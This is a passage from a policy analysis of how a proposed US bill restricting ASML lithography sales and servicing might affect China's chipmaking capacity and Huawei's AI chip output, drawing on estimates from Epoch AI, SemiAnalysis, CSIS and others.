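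Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the ASML machines in China. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* mentioned "dozens" of high-end machines bought over the past decade. The number of immersion scanners of all kinds must be much higher. ASML sold about 130 of them worldwide in 2024, and if 70% went to China, as the Select Committee found, China received about 90 that year alone.

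### What SMIC and Huawei can make

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found that SMIC had improved density but still trailed global rivals badly in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

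Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can process differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast SMIC's capacity. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relayed what unnamed sources told Nikkei about China as a whole. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reported a target that industry sources had described to CSIS.

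| Reported by | Wafers a month | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | A "conservative" forecast for SMIC at 7nm and below |
| TrendForce | Under 20,000 in early 2026, rising to 100,000 within one to two years | Current output and a national goal for 7nm and 5nm-class chips |
| Wccftech | 50,000 at the end of 2025 | SMIC's own target for 7nm |

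The delay between adding capacity and producing chips may explain part of the gap. A new line can take a long time to fill, and JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Many of the chips do not work. CSIS put SMIC's yield at 7nm at about 20% for fully functional chips, Wccftech reported. Large chips suffer most. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (single pieces of silicon) is roughly

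e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area).

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, and about 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die. Huawei chose dies of about 400 square millimetres for its next chip, the Ascend 950, probably to improve yields.

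At a 20% yield, SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month would be enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, by Wccftech's calculation, or 4.8 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made only 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Many of the dies came from companies other than SMIC. TechInsights found that TSMC had made the main dies in the 910C and that Samsung and SK Hynix had supplied the memory, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025).

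Epoch AI attributes the low output to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SemiAnalysis also expected SMIC to stop being Huawei's bottleneck. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, described SMIC's capacity as an immediate limit on China's attempt to replace Nvidia. Both can be right, because the Chinese government was reportedly rationing SMIC's capacity in late 2025 to give Huawei priority, so Huawei's smaller rivals could be short of wafers while Huawei is short of memory.

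Whatever the cause, the output is small by American standards. Epoch AI converts each chip's processing power into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On that measure, Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate of 5.3% for 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's figure is below 1%, but it covers only one Huawei model and compares it with all US-designed chips.

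### What a ban on new scanners would do

If ASML could no longer sell immersion scanners to China, Chinese fabs would still have the ones they own. A rough calculation suggests that they own many more than their advanced lines need.

ASML rates its NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour. At 60% of that speed, one scanner would complete about 120,000 exposures a month. If each 7nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, a fab processing 45,000 wafers a month would need 15 scanners. It might need twice as many in practice, since difficult layers take longer and fabs often reserve a machine for particular layers. Even 30 would be only a third of the number China probably bought in 2024.

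Chinese fabs also use immersion scanners to make memory and 28nm chips, so moving the scanners to 7nm lines would reduce production of those chips. But the Chinese government already rations SMIC's capacity and could order the move.

A sales ban would matter more for China's longer-term plans. According to TrendForce, some of Nikkei's sources said Beijing wanted another 500,000 wafers of advanced capacity by 2030. Adding that much would take 170 to 330 more scanners, on the same assumptions. The ban would thus have little effect on SMIC's output in the first year or two, but it could have a large effect by the end of the decade unless Chinese companies had learned to make the machines by then.

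### What keeps a scanner running

Ending the servicing of existing machines could take effect sooner. TrendForce reported that the Chinese trade outlet ICSmart judged that the bill's limits on maintenance would be more severe than a ban on new tools alone. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees. According to its page *Customer support*, a stopped machine can cost up to thousands of euros a minute.

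The light in an immersion scanner comes from an excimer laser, which sends electrical discharges through a gas of argon, fluorine and neon. The discharges wear out the electrodes, so engineers have to replace the chamber that holds them. The light then passes through the projection lens and a thin film of water to the wafer, which sits on a stage that moves quickly and stops within nanometres of its target. Heat, wear and dirt gradually shift all these parts out of alignment. Engineers print test patterns, measure the errors and correct them in software.

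ChinaTalk interviewed people in government and industry about which of this work China could take over. The table combines ChinaTalk's findings with the fact that no Chinese company is known to make immersion scanners in volume.

| Part or task | What goes wrong | Could China replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Chambers wear out and gas becomes contaminated | Perhaps, since Beijing RSLaser makes light sources |
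| Projection lens | Ultraviolet light and dirt slowly damage it | Apparently not; Zeiss makes ASML's lenses |
| Wafer stage and the table that holds the wafer | Surfaces wear and position sensors drift | Mostly with parts from other machines |
| Water system under the lens | Worn seals and particles cause flaws | Cleaning yes, precise new parts doubtful |
| Routine calibration | Layers stop lining up | Yes, by local engineers with the right software |
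| Diagnostic software and updates | Faults become harder to find | Existing versions may keep working, but ASML controls new ones |

The lens is the hardest part to replace but also one of the slowest to fail. A fab would probably have trouble first with worn stages, sensors and other precision parts for which it had no spares.

### Would the machines stop within a year?

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in advanced fabs to be inoperable within a year if servicing ends. Before the bill existed, a post on the Tom's Hardware forum, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, similarly warned that machines might stop working the following year. Neither source gives failure rates. CNAS more cautiously wrote only that China would "struggle" to keep its lithography equipment running.

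An estimate of about a year could come from how quickly laser chambers wear out. A modern excimer laser can fire 6,000 times a second, and its chamber typically lasts for tens of billions of pulses. At that rate, a laser that fires a third of the time emits about 63 billion pulses a year. A busy fab with no spare chambers and no other supplier could therefore lose many of its light sources within a year or so.

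But the laser is also the major part for which China has a possible domestic supplier. Unauthorised companies sell copied parts for many kinds of chip tool, and Chinese fabs already take consumable parts from one machine to repair another, an industry executive told Nikkei Asia. Suppose a company has 100 scanners, and in one year the lens fails in ten of them and the wafer stage fails in another ten. Without spare parts, 80 would still work. If engineers used the stages from the machines with broken lenses to repair the other ten, they could keep 90 running.

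ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, according to ChinaTalk, and subcontractors do some of the work. If the foreign companies left, Chinese fabs could also hire the same people at higher salaries. But they would lose the specialists who fly in from the Netherlands for difficult repairs, and probably the help of ASML's designers with unfamiliar faults.

There is a partial precedent in YMTC, a memory chipmaker from which Lam, KLA and Applied Materials withdrew staff after the American rule of October 2022. YMTC kept making chips, and Nikkei Asia reported in early 2026 that it was beginning one of its largest expansions. However, ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing their machines there. YMTC's survival is therefore good evidence that a chipmaker can manage without vendor support for etching and deposition tools, but weak evidence that it can do so for scanners.

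A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a sudden stop, and it would probably affect SMIC's most advanced chips first. Multi-patterning requires several exposures to line up almost perfectly. A scanner that has drifted by a few nanometres may be useless for making 7nm chips but still good enough for 28nm ones. SMIC could keep most of its machines running but still lose many of its advanced chips to lower yields.

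### Etching and deposition

The bill has less leverage over etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judged Chinese tools close to the required standard. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).

Sales are an imperfect measure of quality. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, published in 2025, reported that SMIC and CXMT had lost significant yield because they used domestic equipment. Atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time, is still a clear weakness.

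Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign components. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that companies on the Entity List could not get American parts but could replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. In etching and deposition, the bill's restrictions on foreign parts for Chinese toolmakers may therefore matter more than its limits on finished machines. Customers who could no longer buy from Lam or Tokyo Electron would turn to Naura, which might be unable to fill their orders without foreign parts.

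### China's own lithography machines

The best-known Chinese lithography company, SMEE, has sold machines for 90nm chips. Its immersion scanner, the SSA/800-10W, had not been confirmed in production use when Tom's Hardware reported on the MATCH Act in April. An executive at a Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia in 2025 about visiting a customer whose SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in place.

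The newer challenger is Shanghai Yuliangsheng, which has support from Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner. It was designed for 28nm chips, but SMIC could in principle use multi-patterning to make 7nm chips with it. Chiu wrote in 2026 that China's immersion machines were still not ready for production.

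China is further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Asia Times reported that a professor in Harbin had developed a different EUV light source in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* put even China's DUV machines at least a decade behind ASML's. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography to matter until after 2030.

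China may not need a decade to escape the bill's controls, even though it is a decade behind ASML. ASML began shipping immersion scanners that can make 7nm chips about ten years ago, so an equivalent of an old ASML model would be enough. Building it in large numbers and keeping it reliable would be harder. Under the House texts, Chinese companies would have to do this by about the end of 2031 to escape the controls before the bill expires.

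### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

ASML's finance chief predicted that the bill would push China to develop rival technology faster. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* similarly argued that earlier controls were producing "a more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push".

China wanted to make its own chipmaking tools well before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the targets in a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Beijing announced in 2015. Domestic companies were to supply half of China's 90nm lithography machines by 2020, and to make immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The government would probably have paid for this research even without American controls.

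The controls changed what Chinese fabs bought. A chipmaker with a free choice will usually buy the best machine, which leaves local suppliers with few customers to learn from. Once SMIC could not count on American tools, it had a reason to accept worse Chinese ones and help improve them. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that fabs shared the settings they used on leading foreign machines so that local suppliers could adjust their own machines. Revenue at China's five largest toolmakers grew by 473% after 2019. CSET concluded that the controls had almost certainly increased demand for Chinese tools.

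Yet Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress in lithography, where the controls started earliest and have been strictest. They have done much better in simple test equipment, which the controls barely affect. CSET found that they gained 24 percentage points of the world market for linear and discrete test tools in five years and now hold 69% of it. Their progress seems to depend more on how hard a tool is to make than on how strong their incentive is to make it.

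China's incentive to replace foreign technology may already be close to its maximum. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted industry observers who called the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. State media have reason to sound confident, but if the observers are right, the MATCH Act would add little to China's motivation, except perhaps in immersion lithography, where fabs can still choose ASML.

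Chinese engineers also learn how to build their own machines from imported ones. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often bought foreign tools to take them apart. CNAS argued that sales and servicing already spread this knowledge, so allowing both to continue would not slow China's toolmakers. Ball (2025) told a House hearing that gaps in the tool controls had "meaningfully enabled" China's progress in advanced chipmaking.

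Servicing can also reduce how much Chinese engineers learn about the machines. ASML wants to keep maintaining its machines partly because Chinese companies that took over the work might learn its secrets, according to *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. An engineer who can get a new part from ASML has little need to understand how to make it. Ending servicing would stop ASML's experts from teaching Chinese engineers, but it would also force those engineers to teach themselves.

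Even a control that speeds up Chinese research can leave China worse off for years. Suppose Chinese companies would make a good immersion scanner by 2033 if fabs could keep buying from ASML, and by 2031 if they could not. A ban starting in 2027 would bring self-sufficiency forward by two years but deprive China of new scanners for four. Whether that would benefit the United States depends largely on how much the AI chips of 2027 to 2031 matter compared with later ones.

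### Stockpiling before the deadline

Chinese companies have bought ahead of controls before. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before new restrictions took effect. Huawei was still using that stockpile in 2026. Chinese fabs also bought €8.92 billion of machines from ASML in 2024, or 41% of the company's system sales that year, according to Nikkei Asia.

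The bill's deadline would give Chinese chipmakers another chance to stockpile tools before the controls take effect. If ASML delivered immersion scanners to China at its 2024 rate, about 37 more would arrive in 150 days and 59 in 240. By the earlier estimate, 37 scanners could support at least 55,000 advanced wafers a month, more than SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could process at the end of 2025.

ASML probably could not deliver many more than that, because its customers already want more machines than it can make. Each scanner also has to be installed, and the bill as introduced would count installation after the deadline as servicing.

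Parts are easier to stockpile. A ban on servicing would have much less effect on a fab that had stored two years' supply of laser chambers, seals and wafer tables, and Chinese companies have had time to prepare because the bill has been public since April. BIS could limit stockpiling by restricting parts early under its existing powers. Otherwise, a longer deadline for allies would also give Chinese companies longer to stockpile.

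### Forecasts of the bill's effect

No published forecast appears to quantify how much the bill would reduce China's output of AI chips. The closest is *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis from the research firm Capstone, in which Suri (2026) wrote that a ban on exports of immersion scanners would "effectively cripple" China's ability to make leading-edge logic chips at scale, assuming effective enforcement around the world. Even then, the scanners already in China make a quick collapse unlikely unless servicing ends too.

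ChinaTalk expected the bill to make a substantive difference but not to be a "silver bullet". It thought advanced chipmaking in China could end for some years if ASML's machines did stop working. CSIS concluded that an abrupt cutoff would reduce memory production at CXMT and YMTC, which rely heavily on ASML, and push up memory prices worldwide.

Epoch AI's forecast offers a baseline, though it does not model the bill. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The main assumption, taken from SemiAnalysis's estimates, is that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip.

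CXMT is one of the companies whose factories the bill covers. The table shows how Epoch AI's figure would change if CXMT stopped expanding in mid-August 2027, around when a 240-day deadline could expire. The last row also subtracts an arbitrary one-fifth of the remaining capacity to account for machine breakdowns.

| Assumption about CXMT | Huawei's output in 2028, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
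| Expands as SemiAnalysis expects | Just under 1 million |
| Stops expanding in August 2027 | About 750,000 |
| Stops expanding and loses a fifth of its capacity | About 600,000 |

The second row shows close to the largest effect that a ban on sales alone could have by 2028, because it assumes that CXMT has no tools in storage and cannot buy Chinese replacements. The effect would grow with time. If CXMT would otherwise have held its capacity at 100,000 wafers through 2029, the same freeze would cut Huawei's 2029 output by more than half.

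A fall from 1% to 0.6% of Nvidia's output would be small relative to Nvidia's total, but it would leave a Chinese AI company that could not buy American chips with 40% fewer of the best domestic ones. Smuggling HBM could make up much of the difference, since Huawei needs only the memory and not the machines that make it. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but a small fraction of that amount would cancel the losses in the table.
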